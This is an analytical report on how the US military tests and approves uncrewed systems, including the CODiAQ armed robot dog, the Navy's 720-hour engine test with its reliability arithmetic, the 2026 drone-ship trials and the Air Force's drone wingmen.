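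The test command has recently given commanders more freedom to take risks. Its releases used to specify a unit, a place and an expiry date. Now a release may have no expiry date as long as the hardware and software stay the same, and the command rates each hazard both with and without its controls. In the turret example, a commander would see that the risk is medium if soldiers stay out of the gun's arc and serious if they do not, and could decide that a particular exercise justified letting them walk in front of the gun. Giving both ratings is more honest than giving one, but it also makes it easier for a commander in a hurry to drop the control that the lower rating depended on.

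The work has become faster too. *ATEC accelerates safety confirmation for Skyhammer c-UAS* (Harris, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the command took five days to issue a safety document for Skyhammer, a British system for stopping drones. The test manager reviewed the manuals and questioned the manufacturer. That can be enough to find a hazard in the design, but not a fault in an individual machine, such as a loose wire. The command has also waived some releases altogether, and a 2026 Pentagon order against repeating weapons safety reviews favors a faster process.

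### CODiAQ and its operator

Skyborne Technologies, an Australian company, makes CODiAQ (Controller Operated Direct Action Quadruped) by mounting its weapons on Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a walking robot about the size of a large dog. The buyer can choose a five-tube 40 mm grenade launcher or a ten-round shotgun, according to Soldier Systems' *AUSA 25* (2025). The shotgun can also break open doors.

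In May 2026 the robot received what Skyborne calls a Limited Safety Release, after tests by the Army's test command at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. Foreign coverage, such as a report by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, is based on the company's press release, which HeliOps carried. The Army does not appear to have published its own statement. The release quotes the government's programme manager, Michael Trexler, who promised a "rigorous emphasis on system safety, operator control, and risk management". It does not define "limited", so the public does not know who may use the robot, where, or how close other soldiers may stand.

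The $6.5 million fixed-price contract covers 14 robots and 28 weapon payloads. That is about $464,000 per robot, including two weapons for each, training, and two years of maintenance. The money comes from a research and development budget under the Pentagon office for special operations.

One person operates CODiAQ with a handheld controller. The robot walks and finds its own way over the ground, and its software recognises possible targets and calculates the aim. Skyborne Technologies (2025) advertised that this frees the operator to concentrate on the mission, and that operators need only a few days of training. CODiAQ is an advance on SWORDS, whose operator had to steer, and on the robots at Fort Carson, which each needed two operators.

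Skyborne does not say in its announcements who selects the target. CODiAQ's name and Trexler's reference to operator control suggest that a person does. If so, the weapon would be semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, provided it cannot also select targets by itself.

Self-directed walking also makes uncommanded movement, the hazard that troubled SWORDS, harder to test for. When a soldier steers a robot, testers can count every movement without a command as a fault. CODiAQ is supposed to move without detailed commands, so testers need a narrower definition of failure, such as the muzzle of an armed weapon pointing at the operator. The software will probably change often, and each change that affects safety means amending the release.

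Trexler expected to deliver the robots and hold live-fire training with special operations troops in October 2026. By early December neither the company nor the government appeared to have published results, and it is unclear whether the training took place. In May Militarnyi's *U.S. Special Operations Forces to Test CODiAQ Assault Robot Dog* had cautioned that the robot was at an early stage and might not meet every military requirement.

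### Whether "combat evaluation" is still testing

The safety release allows CODiAQ to enter operational testing and "combat evaluations" with units of US Special Operations Command and an unnamed foreign ally. Skyborne's announcement refers to established frameworks for combat evaluation but doesn't describe them. "Combat evaluation" could mean a realistic exercise or taking the robot on a raid.

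The paperwork mostly suggests that CODiAQ is in testing. According to an archived Army guide, *Safety Verification*, a unit needs a safety release to try equipment and a safety confirmation to keep it afterwards. CODiAQ has only the safety release, and no one has announced a materiel release for it. By contrast, the Army approved an urgent materiel release for a new anti-vehicle munition and then fielded it to a cavalry regiment in December 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *XM204 terrain-shaping munition achieves Urgent Materiel Release*.

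But these labels are unreliable. Skyhammer received a safety confirmation just for a demonstration, and special operations forces have their own authority to buy equipment. Parts of the CODiAQ contract also look more like fielding. The company will deliver the robots in a "total package fielding event", the Army's term for handing over equipment with its spares and training, and will keep them at a high rate of readiness for two years.

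How troops use the robot is a better guide to whether it has been fielded. If they take it on a real mission, they are using it operationally, which fits Directive 3000.09's definition of fielding. People near the robot face the same danger whether or not the mission is also an evaluation. For the officials who may order more, it is still a test, because a research contract for 14 robots does not commit them to buying more. SWORDS, by contrast, had approval for combat and an authorised order for 80 more, but commanders treated it as an experiment.

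There is a good argument for evaluating robots in combat, as Russia and Ukraine have both done in their war, because no test range reproduces a real enemy. But a combat evaluation measures rare faults poorly. Even if each of the 14 robots completed 20 missions, the total of 280 would fall short of the 299 needed in the turret example. The evaluation would also need a rule, set in advance, for what happens after the first unexpected movement, and the robots would have to do the job they were bought for. The three SWORDS robots stayed behind sandbags and nobody fired their guns, so the Army gained almost no evidence about armed robots in combat.

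## The US Navy's 720-hour engine test: what a reliability test proves

The Army's ground-robot trials had few published pass marks, but Congress wrote one into law for the US Navy's uncrewed ships. Under the defence authorization act for fiscal 2021, the Navy could not begin formal development of a large or medium uncrewed ship until an engine system had run for 720 hours, or 30 days, without anyone touching it. Six systems passed. The arithmetic behind such a test is simple and applies to any robot that has to work several times in a row.

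### What Congress feared

The large ship was to be 200 to 300 feet long and carry 16 to 32 missile tubes, giving the crewed fleet extra missiles. Sailors on other ships would oversee targeting and firing. They could not change filters, tighten leaking joints or restart pumps in the engine room, as a crew normally does, so a clogged fuel filter could leave the ship adrift.

The Navy wanted its uncrewed ships to run for at least 30 days without maintenance or repair. The Senate Armed Services Committee knew of no uncrewed vessel of comparable size or complexity that had done so. In a 2020 report quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2021), the committee noted that the Pentagon's prototypes had run continuously for two to three days and were about a quarter of the planned ship's tonnage. The Navy nevertheless intended to award a construction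 contract in fiscal 2022, while it was still developing the technology and deciding what the ship was for.

The committee first proposed a tougher test, with two different main engines and two different generators each running for 1,080 hours. Negotiators from the two chambers cut this to one propulsion system, one electrical system and 720 hours. Section 122 of the final act requires a demonstration on land lasting "not less than 720 continuous hours", with no maintenance or repair of any kind. The Navy could not award a contract for detailed design or construction until it had met this and some other conditions. Afterwards it could use only the types of system that had qualified.

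The original 1,080 hours would have exceeded the 30-day requirement by half. The final figure of 720 hours equals the length of the mission, and nothing in the committee reports suggests that anyone derived it from a reliability target.

Congress was more lenient about software. Another section of the act listed autonomous navigation and collision avoidance among the ship's critical systems. The Navy had to certify that it had demonstrated these systems before it could buy a vessel with research money. But if they fell short of the required performance, the Navy needed only a plan for reaching it.

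### Six clean runs

The first system to pass was a 1,550-kilowatt Caterpillar diesel generator, which the shipbuilder Bollinger tested with Carter Machinery in Chesapeake, Virginia. NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-buying command, announced the result in December 2023. According to NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Successfully Completes Large Unmanned Surface Vessel Testing Milestone* (2023), the generator ran for 100 hours before the 720-hour test began, and nobody could intervene or do maintenance during the test.

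Three more systems had passed by March 2024. NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Achieves Significant Engine Testing Milestones* (2024) explains that a system failed if it developed any problem that would have needed maintenance during 30 days on an uncrewed ship. An engine could therefore run for all 30 days and still fail, for example because of a worsening oil leak.

NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024) reported a total of six systems by December 2024. They used engines from Caterpillar, Cummins and MTU, and included propulsion engines and generators.

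The last test, in Utah, lasted 78 days, from 19 June to 5 September, although 820 hours of running takes only about 34 days. NAVSEA does not explain the difference. The extra time may have gone to preparation or to a failed first attempt. A pass after a failed attempt would be weaker evidence of reliability, because even an engine with a 50 per cent chance of completing 30 days has an 87.5 per cent chance of passing at least once in three tries. None of the announcements includes the number of attempts.

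A test on land also leaves out salt air, rolling, and the sediment that waves stir up in a fuel tank. The law sets the number of hours but not the engine's load, which the announcements also omit. In January 2026 Blue Water reported more than 1,000 hours of testing at sea for its propulsion system, according to Marine Link's *Blue Water Surpasses 1000 Hours of Ocean-Based Testing* (2026). The ocean is a more realistic setting, but 1,000 hours in total is a weaker result than 720 hours in a row if engineers could service the machinery between trips.

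### What one clean run proves

Let R be the engine's reliability, the probability that it completes a 720-hour run without a failure. R is unknown. Testers want to claim that it is at least some target value, while limiting the risk of claiming this wrongly. The number of failure-free runs they need follows in four steps.

1. If every run has the same probability of success, and no run affects another, the probability of n clean runs in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ.
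2. Suppose the engine is actually worse than the target. Its probability of producing n clean runs, and so misleading the testers, is then less than the target value raised to the power n.
3. For a confidence level C, the testers accept a risk of at most 1 − C of being misled. With R now standing for the target, they need Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C.
4. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since R is below 1, ln(R) is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality: **n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)**.

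A single run without failure can demonstrate a reliability no higher than 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. At 80 per cent confidence, it shows only that the engine has at least a 20 per cent chance of completing another run, because an engine with a 20 per cent chance would still pass one test in five.

To show a reliability of 90 per cent at the same confidence, testers need ln(0.2) / ln(0.9) = 15.3 runs, rounded up to 16. Sixteen 720-hour runs take 11,520 hours, or 480 days on one test stand.

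| Reliability to be shown | Clean runs at 80% confidence | Engine hours | Clean runs at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 2,160 | 5 |
| 80% | 8 | 5,760 | 14 |
| 90% | 16 | 11,520 | 29 |
| 95% | 32 | 23,040 | 59 |
| 99% | 161 | 115,920 | 299 |

The 29 supply runs and 299 turret missions in the earlier examples came from the same formula and appear in the last column. The formula works only if there are no failures. If one run fails, testers need 29 runs in total, instead of 16, to show 90 per cent reliability at 80 per cent confidence.

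The assumption that runs are independent and identical is easy to violate. If testers put one engine through all 16 runs, it wears, and its reliability in the last run may be lower than in the first. If every run uses the same batch of very clean fuel, all the results may be better than a ship would get with dirtier fuel. Testing 16 engines side by side would take one month instead of 16 and would reveal differences between engines, but it would not measure wear after the first month.

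### Why the six passes do not add up

The six passes came from six different systems, each with its own unknown reliability. Six clean runs of a single system would show a reliability of at least 76 per cent at 80 per cent confidence, but one pass from each of six systems does not show this for every system. Suppose five of them never fail and the sixth completes only one run in five, which would be a serious problem for a ship that relied on it. All six would still pass one time in five, so the results cannot rule this out at 80 per cent confidence.

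Pooling makes more sense when the machines share a design. Two Caterpillar engines from the same family may have the same fuel pump, for instance, so evidence about the pump in one applies to the other. Even then, testers have to argue that the shared parts are the ones likely to fail.

Earlier data on the same engine can save much more testing. Diesel engines of this kind are used commercially, and their makers have records from customers. Suppose those records contain 20 comparable 30-day runs without a failure. Testers might count each as half a run, because the ships and fuel were different. That would give them ten runs, so they would need only six new ones to reach 16. Testers have to judge how much to count each earlier run, and they should decide and defend the figure before they see the new results.

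However, most commercial engines have people maintaining them. If a ship's engineer changed the oil every 250 hours, the engine may have run for 20,000 hours without trouble but never for 720 hours without maintenance. Its service record is good evidence that the crankshaft is durable, but it doesn't reliably show how long the oil lasts.

The 20 per cent figure seems far too low for a well-known diesel because the formula leaves out all earlier experience with the engine. An engineer who knows the model could reasonably expect it to do much better, but that confidence would come mostly from the model's history and only a little from the Navy's test.

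### Failures per hour, and how engineers reduce them

Mean time between failures is the total running time divided by the number of failures. If several engines run for a total of 10,000 hours and fail five times, the mean is 2,000 hours. If the failure rate is constant, the probability of running for a time t without failure is e^(−t/M), where M is the mean time between failures, so an engine is more likely than not to fail before it reaches the mean. An engine with a mean of 720 hours has only a 37 per cent chance of completing a 720-hour run. For a 90 per cent chance, it needs a mean of about 6,800 hours, more than nine months. Real engines often fail more when they are new, because of bad parts or assembly, and again when they are old. The 100 hours of preliminary running may have exposed some early faults, in which case the Navy would need to run in each ship's engines too before relying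 on the result.

Reliability growth is the improvement that comes from finding failures and fixing their causes. Suppose a new engine fails ten times in its first 1,000 hours of testing. Engineers redesign a seal and a sensor, and it fails four times in the next 1,000 hours and twice in the 1,000 after that. The mean time between failures has risen from 100 hours to 250 and then 500. Averaging all 3,000 hours would give about 190, which is wrong for all three versions. Testers instead plot the trend to see whether the fixes are working and how much more testing the engine is likely to need. A clean run contributes little to reliability growth because it gives engineers no failure to fix. NAVSEA wrote that the team behind the last engine would use lessons from the test to make future models more reliable, which should make those models better but also different from the one that passed.

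The 720-hour test was much better at rejecting poor engines than at certifying good ones. An engine with a mean time between failures of 100 hours would have less than one chance in 1,000 of passing on its first attempt. Congress was worried about machinery that could not run for much more than a few days, and one run was a sensible and fairly cheap way to screen it out. Requiring 16 runs from each of six teams would have taken more than 69,000 engine hours before anyone had settled the ship's design.

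An engine is also only one part of a ship. If a voyage depends on ten separate systems, and each has a 90 per cent chance of lasting the month, the chance that all ten do is about 35 per cent. Designers can improve the odds with spares. If a ship has two independent engines, either of which can bring it home, and each has a 90 per cent chance of lasting the month, the chance that at least one does is 99 per cent.

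### Why hours suit engines better than software

Running hours are a fair measure of how much testing a diesel engine has had, because one hour of steady running is much like another. They are a poorer measure for navigation software, which does not wear out but fails when it meets a situation that its developers handled badly. Such situations are not spread evenly over time.

Suppose a ship's software mishandles one in 20 close encounters with fishing boats. In a 720-hour trial in mid-ocean, it might have two such encounters and a 90 per cent chance of making no errors. In a trial of the same length near a busy coast, it might have 60, and the chance would fall to about 5 per cent. In a column that the Congressional Research Service quotes, Evan Karlik put traffic through the Singapore Strait at nearly 100,000 ships a year, or about 270 a day. A day there might test collision avoidance more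 thoroughly than weeks in the open Pacific.

Testers can count encounters instead of hours. They list the situations that matter, such as a ferry crossing ahead at night or a tanker overtaking in fog, and record how many they have covered. The zero-failure formula still applies within each type of situation, as long as the trials vary as much as real encounters do. Passing the same cooperative tugboat 59 times without a failure does not show 95 per cent reliability with fishing fleets. As with the infantry robot's camera, there are too many combinations of conditions to test them all at sea.

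A computer can simulate 299 fog encounters overnight and repeat them after every software update. But these runs show only how the software performs in the simulated sea. If the simulated radar leaves out the false echoes that waves produce, the software could pass every run and then, on a real boat, swerve to avoid obstacles that aren't there. Testers therefore need to stage some of the same encounters with real boats and check that the results agree.

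A navy can restrict a ship's operation in conditions where it has not been tested. It might allow the ship to steer itself only in open water and good visibility, and put people aboard elsewhere. The large ship's draft requirements included a limit of this kind, even though the engines had been shown to run for a month unattended. In June 2024 GAO reported that the requirements called for several sailors aboard at times, such as when entering or leaving port, because of the limits of current autonomy. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) includes GAO's assessment.

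Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and reached a similar view of the limits of testing. They point out that established methods need the possible behaviours to be bounded well enough "for a sample to stand for the whole", though not listed in full. AI agents that choose their own tools and remember earlier sessions make that condition harder to meet, and an agent with a memory may have changed since testers examined it a week earlier. The paper argues that testers can still support narrow claims about a defined set of missions if someone decides when the evidence expires. It covers command systems and excludes simpler software, so its warnings apply less strongly to a navigation program that follows fixed rules.

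Congress has begun to consider requirements based on the situations a vessel must handle. A House subcommittee's draft for fiscal 2027 would require the Navy to ensure that uncrewed vessels can operate autonomously when communications and satellite navigation are degraded or lost, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. An enemy would try to create these conditions. The committee's summary gives no pass mark, such as how long a vessel must keep operating or how far it may drift off course.

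### What became of the large ship

The Navy postponed buying the first production ship from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2027, when it planned to pay an estimated $497.6 million for it. It wanted more time to settle the requirements and design and to test the machinery's reliability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2024).

In January 2025, a month after NAVSEA announced the sixth pass, Rear Admiral William Daly, who directed the Navy's requirements for surface warships, said he doubted the large ship would ever reach the fleet. He called it "exquisite, expensive [and] unpalatable", and wanted one cheap design that many shipyards could build and that could carry missiles or sensors in containers. Later that year the Navy merged the large and medium programmes into the Modular Attack Surface Craft.

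The Navy therefore appears never to have made the decision about the large ship that the engine test was supposed to inform. The ship's machinery had met the legal standard, but the Navy cancelled the ship because of its cost and complexity. The cancellation left untested the senators' 2020 prediction that qualifying the engines first would deliver useful ships sooner. The work was not all wasted, since NAVSEA described the last engine as eligible for future uncrewed vessels.

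The negotiated text of the fiscal 2026 defence act also kept the 720-hour figure, but applied it at a different stage. Construction contracts for medium and large uncrewed vessels would have to include a 720-hour demonstration of several key systems without maintenance. The Navy could not accept delivery until the demonstration succeeded, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Congress Wants Navy Drone Ships Built With No Crew Option* (2025). Testing the equipment that the builder will deliver provides better evidence than testing a sample engine, but a failure would come after the Navy had paid for much of the ship.

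The same text would bar the Navy from ordering the first batch of the new craft until it certified that they had no crew support systems. Captain Matt Lewis, the programme manager, had complained that allowing for people on board added requirements, cost and complications. Leaving out crew support systems should make the craft cheaper, but the Navy could then no longer send a few sailors along when it doesn't trust the software or a pump. In 2026 the Navy asked companies for medium-vessel prototypes. It planned to test them on the water by the end of September and have the vessels operating during the following fiscal year, according to Shephard Media's *US Navy to acquire and test uncrewed surface vessel prototypes*.

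## The US Navy's 2026 drone-ship trials: a demonstration that led to a purchase

On 29 September 2026 the US Navy ordered 30 medium-sized uncrewed ships, six months after it opened the competition. Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries (HII) and Saronic Technologies will build ten each, at an average cost of $40 million per ship. All three had passed sea trials that included a voyage of about 26 hours.

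### From 25 proposals to seven vessels

The Navy had merged its large and medium drone ships into one programme, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, which lasted eight months. Officials closed it because it served one specific mission and they wanted ships that could serve many, according to Military Times' *2 defense tech companies sue US Navy* (2026). On 26 March they replaced it with the Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV) Family of Systems, for ships that carry sensors, weapons or supplies in 40-foot containers.

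The Navy told companies that it was "no longer interested in paying industry to build prototypes", as National Law Review's *Can You Protest an Other Transaction?* (2026) recounts. It wanted designs it could test and then buy. Companies had until 17 April to reply. Officials marked each of the 25 proposals pass or fail on its design, readiness for manufacture and plan for a test on the water. Seven passed, and the U.S. Navy (2026) announced them on 29 May. The seven were the three eventual winners, Leidos, Sea Machines, PacMar Technologies and Birdon.

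A company could take the test with a surrogate vessel instead of the ship it proposed to build. This saved time but can weaken the evidence. Navigation software may transfer fairly well between hulls, but fuel consumption and handling depend on the hull. Saronic, at least, had a ship of its own design available. *All About the Navy’s MUSV* (Collins, 2026) reports that the company's first 180-foot Marauder began trials on the water in June. The Navy does not appear to have published which vessel each company used.

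Accounts differ on when the trials ended. The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026), a commentary by Josh Richards dated 29 November, describes them as due to finish the following month. But the Navy said its September orders resulted from completed trials. Richards probably wrote most of the piece earlier, when the schedule still ran into the autumn. A second phase of testing, open to new entrants, could also have begun by late November.

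### What the trials had to show

The trials tested whether each vessel could perceive the traffic around it, follow the collision regulations by itself and complete a long mission, according to ExecutiveGov's summary of the Navy's announcement.

To perceive traffic, a ship has to detect other vessels, buoys and land, and estimate where each vessel is heading. Testers could measure detection by sending a wooden fishing boat towards the ship and recording the distance at which the software detected it. The Navy has not said what detection range counted as a pass, or how often the ships missed objects or reacted to objects that weren't there.

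The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea are the traffic rules for ships. When two powered vessels meet head-on, both turn right. When their paths cross, the one with the other on its right gives way, and the other holds its course and speed. Software can follow these rules fairly easily when two ships meet in open water, but following them is harder when they require judgment. The ship giving way must act early and turn far enough for the other to notice. If it does nothing, the ship with priority must eventually get out of the way. When three ships converge, one may have to give way to the second while holding its course for the third.

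To score this behaviour, testers have to turn the wording into numbers. They might require a turn of at least 30 degrees, begun at least two nautical miles away, and a passing distance of at least half a mile. Two ships approaching each other at 25 and 15 knots cover those two miles in three minutes, so a late detection leaves little time. Some of the test boats should break the rules, because real ones do. If testers staged one encounter an hour for 26 hours and the ship handled every one correctly, they could be 95 per cent confident that its success rate in encounters of that kind was at least 89 per cent.

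The Navy has not disclosed how many encounters each ship had, whether testers staged them, how close the vessels came, or what counted as a breach. It is also unclear whether anyone was on board to take over.

Numbers have been published only for the voyage. Christopher Miller, the acting head of the Navy's robotics programmes, told reporters that the boats had to run for roughly 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles on a single input from a control station. The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B* relays this and the requirements for the ships from USNI News.

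| | Requirement for the ship | Published condition of the voyage |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2,500 nautical miles | More than 360 nautical miles |
| Time under way | 100 hours, at the required speed | About 26 hours |
| Speed | 25 knots | None given, but 360 miles in 26 hours is an average of about 14 knots |
| Sea | Sea state 4, with waves up to about eight feet | None given |
| Load | Up to 25 metric tons, in at least two 40-foot containers | None given |

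A vessel could meet the published conditions by covering a seventh of the required range at 14 knots, little more than half the required speed of 25. For conventional hulls, the power needed rises roughly with the cube of speed, so 14 knots takes less than a fifth of the power needed for 25. The voyage was therefore a weak test of engines and fuel tanks. The Navy may have measured top speed and fuel use separately and calculated the range from them, but it has not released such results.

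The limit of one input was demanding because the ship had to go more than a day without anyone correcting its course, whereas the Army's early ground robots needed constant steering. But a trial in which the operator does nothing cannot show whether an operator would notice a problem and intervene in time.

Military Times' *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* (2026) lists further requirements from the solicitation. The ship must survive sea state 7, in which waves reach 20 to 30 feet, and report its own condition to the control station. It must also be able to operate with all radio emissions switched off, which makes the collision regulations much harder to follow. Radar is a radio emission, so a silent ship has to watch for traffic with cameras and other passive sensors, and cameras work badly in fog. The ship also cannot report a fault to its operator while silent.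 No published account of the trials mentions a run in this mode.

### Six passes and three orders

Leidos, PacMar and Sea Machines completed their trials, and each received $15 million but no order. The Navy had promised that sum to any company that fulfilled its prototype agreement. Passing also made a company eligible for production but did not guarantee it. Miller said the Navy chose the three winners for the best mix of autonomy performance, design, production schedule and cost. Without the scores, outsiders cannot tell whether Leidos lost because its software performed worse or because its ship would cost more or arrive later. Leidos, PacMar and Sea Machines can still win orders through a Pentagon online marketplace for drones.

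Reports conflict about the seventh entrant, Birdon. Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (2026) lists it among the companies that completed testing, while USNI News reported that it did not meet the requirements. USNI is probably right, because Birdon is not on the Navy's list of $15 million payments.

Six of the seven entrants passed, which is a high rate. The paper round may have removed the weak designs, or the test may have been easy.

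The Navy is easing the requirements for the next phase. Its call for proposals, published six days before the awards, does not require high speed or refuelling at sea. Miller said he was backing off the more challenging requirements to have "a healthy competitive industrial base", so that more companies could compete. A fleet commander might have wanted to hear first how the change would affect the ships' missions. Slower ships may be good enough for carrying supplies, and the Navy had said in July that the next phase would include logistics vessels.

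### What the court decided about Saildrone

Two of the eighteen companies that did not reach the sea trials sued. The US Court of Federal Claims first had to decide whether it could hear the case, because the Navy was using other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most procurement law. On 29 October Judge Philip Hadji ruled that it could. He treated the competition as a step in buying the ships because only companies that won a prototype agreement could get the production order. The ruling does not bind the court's other judges, one of whom took a narrower view in 2025, according to Fox Rothschild's *Turn The Lights Back On* (2026). If Hadji's view prevails, companies will be able to challenge how the military applies its criteria in prototype competitions that lead to production.

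Saildrone won its case in an opinion the court made public on 4 November. The Navy had rejected the company because a summary sheet in its proposal listed loaded weights above the ship's stated maximum, but had advanced Sea Machines, whose sheet either had the same problem or left the figures blank. The judge found this treatment arbitrary, according to The Vanguard USA's *Court orders Navy to reevaluate Saildrone MUSV bid* (2026). The Navy has 60 days, until about the end of December, to re-evaluate Saildrone's proposal by the standard it applied to the others. Until then it may commit no more than $1.5 billion of the programme's $2.1 billion to production. The 30 ships cost about $1.2 billion, so the order fits under the limit.

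The ruling concerns paperwork and does not show that Saildrone's ship works. The company's complaint cited 2.5 million nautical miles of operation since 2012, far more than any 26-hour trial could provide, but other vessels covered that distance. Saildrone's entry, Spectre, is a new design.

The other company, Blue Water Autonomy, lost its case. It had planned to use a catamaran for the test, although the ship it proposed to build has a single hull. The Navy found the catamaran unrepresentative, and the judge considered that reasonable. The Navy did therefore set some limit on surrogates, which makes the trial results a little more credible.

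### Whether the 720-hour rule applied

The voyage lasted less than 4 per cent as long as the earlier 720-hour engine test. Passing that test was a condition for formal development, which the Navy skipped this time, and NAVSEA described the requirement as applying to large ships. The requirement therefore probably did not prevent the purchase, though it is not public whether the 30 ships will use any of the six engine systems that passed.

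The fiscal 2026 version would require a 720-hour demonstration before delivery. It refers to construction contracts, whereas the September orders are other transaction agreements, and it is unclear from reports of the awards whether the requirement applies to them. If it does, the most demanding reliability test will come after the Navy has ordered all 30 ships.

### Earlier accidents and the Orca submarine

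The Navy had recent reason to be careful about collisions. In July 2025, a small drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat ran into its side and vaulted over its deck. Reuters, which obtained video, reported that one boat came from Saronic and the other from BlackSea Technologies. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain ended up in the water but declined medical attention. Reuters attributed both accidents to a mix of software failures and human error.

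These were much smaller boats, and Saronic has had more than a year to work on its software, so the accidents do not predict how the Marauder will behave. But the failure to avoid a stationary boat, which is about the simplest task under the collision regulations, came when two companies' boats were operating together and people were intervening. A solo voyage does not test those conditions. A 180-foot ship that made the same mistake could sink a fishing boat.

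GAO assessed the MUSV programme in its July 2026 report, using information from January. It found that the Navy had gathered feedback from users but had neither documented nor begun the six other development practices GAO looks for, such as refining the requirements into a basic first version. The assessment is partly out of date, because the Navy published its solicitation two months after the information was collected. The programme's cybersecurity schedule may be a more serious problem. The programme expected to approve its cybersecurity plans by January 2028, several months after the first ships are due, and a ship without a crew has nobody aboard to stop an intruder who has taken over its controls.

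Orca, an uncrewed submarine about the size of a railway carriage, followed the slower approach that the Navy now wants to avoid. The Navy began developing it in fiscal 2017 to lay mines. The prototypes ran about five years late, largely because of trouble obtaining materials and building the pressure vessels that protect equipment at depth. In 2023 the Congressional Research Service quoted a Navy plan under which production might begin in fiscal 2026 if government testing succeeded. The Navy received the first of five prototypes in September 2025, accepting it before every part was ready so that sea testing could start. It expects the other four by January 2027, and plans to demonstrate them at sea and train crews before fielding them.

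Besides its delays, the Orca programme shows the risk of relying on a contractor's existing software. To save time, the programme used software that Boeing had already written for an earlier vehicle. The Navy had no rights to the software's data and could not inspect it, so it depended on Boeing for every change. The new ships will also start with commercial software. If the Navy did not secure better terms, it may struggle to find out why a ship made a bad turn or to check what an update has changed.

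### The case for buying quickly

The Navy's main argument for the marketplace is that it saves time. Major Pentagon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, by GAO's count. In the marketplace, companies pay to mature their own technology and the Navy chooses among finished designs. The hulls are less novel than the software. HII's Romulus has the layout of the boats that carry crews to offshore platforms, and the yard building the first Romulus has long made commercial aluminium vessels, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Takes First Big Unmanned Step, Buying 30 Production MUSV Hulls*. Admirals can also risk an uncrewed ship where they would hesitate to send sailors.

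Richards supports fast experimentation but doubts that a long voyage teaches the Navy very much. He thinks it demonstrates engineering, but that to learn how to use such a ship, the fleet has to operate it repeatedly alongside destroyers, supply ships and Marines, and find out what commanders can do with it when communications degrade. The Navy wants the ships for missions that include strikes and hunting submarines, but no published trial condition involved a weapon or any other working payload.

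Both arguments favour getting ships to sailors soon, but neither shows how many to buy first. Buying two ships from each winner would have let the fleet try all three companies' designs for about $240 million at the average price. An order for 30 gives the shipyards steady work and probably lowers the price per ship, but any flaw the fleet discovers in 2027 may already be in ships under construction. The Air Force accepted a similar risk when it ordered drone wingmen before choosing their combat software.

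### The first deployment, and what remains

*US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* (Seck, 2026) reported on 29 October that one of the Navy's drone boats was deploying for the first time. The boat was probably the prototype Seahawk. According to SOFX's *US Navy names seven contractors for at sea MUSV prototype testing* (2026), the Navy had moved Seahawk into its operational fleet on 14 April and planned to send it out with the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt. "First" presumably means the first deployment as part of the regular fleet, because Seahawk and three other prototypes had already spent five months in the Indo-Pacific.

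Seahawk's builder, Leidos, passed the 2026 trials but did not win an order. Officers can learn from Seahawk's deployment how to use an uncrewed ship alongside a carrier, and it may expose communications problems that no solo voyage would. It will provide much less evidence of how reliable the three winners' ships are, because they have different hulls and, at least in HII's case, different software.

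The yards must build those ships and the Navy must accept them before they are ready for the fleet. The first deliveries are due by the end of September 2027. A new Navy centre must work out tactics and train the people who will direct the ships. Anyone who puts missiles in the containers will have to show that operators can control the missiles from another ship or from shore. Weapons that choose their own targets may also need senior review.

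The law may also require a full operational test. Spending on the 30 ships is well below the $4.5 billion in purchases at which a programme normally counts as major. But the Navy's shipbuilding plan includes another 47 vessels for $3.11 billion through fiscal 2031. With the $2.1 billion Congress has already provided, the total would be about $5.2 billion, so the requirement may depend on whether the Pentagon treats all these ships as one programme.

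## The US Air Force's drone wingmen: production before the combat software was chosen

The US Air Force ordered two kinds of uncrewed jet into production on 17 June 2026, about a year before it expects to choose the main software that will direct them in combat. It wants the jets, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), to fly with crewed fighters and carry extra missiles, sensors or jammers. General Atomics makes the FQ-42A and Anduril makes the FQ-44A. The prototypes are designated YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A.

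The Air Force plans to have more than 150 of the aircraft by the end of the decade, 500 ready for combat by 2032 and eventually about 1,000. The figure of 1,000 began as an assumption of two drones for each of 500 advanced fighters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). The price is secret, but Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, said the Air Force was meeting or beating its goal of a third of an F-35's price, or roughly $30 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

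### What the tests had shown by 17 June

In April 2024 the Air Force chose the two companies from a field of five. It paid them to design, build and flight-test prototypes close to the production version, according to CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. Much of the evidence came after the order, as shown by the main events since then, drawn from U.S. Air Force announcements and press reports.

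| Date | Event | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| August and October 2025 | First flights of the YFQ-42A and then the YFQ-44A | Basic flying only |
| February 2026 | Both designs fly with another company's mission autonomy | One software package on each design |
| From February 2026 | Flights with inert missiles attached | No missile leaves the aircraft |
| 5–12 April 2026 | Airmen operate a YFQ-44A at a simulated forward base | No published count of sorties or faults |
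| 6 April 2026 | A YFQ-42A crashes | |
| **17 June 2026** | **Production order for both designs** | |
| July 2026 | A YFQ-44A fires a missile | Inert missile, digital target |
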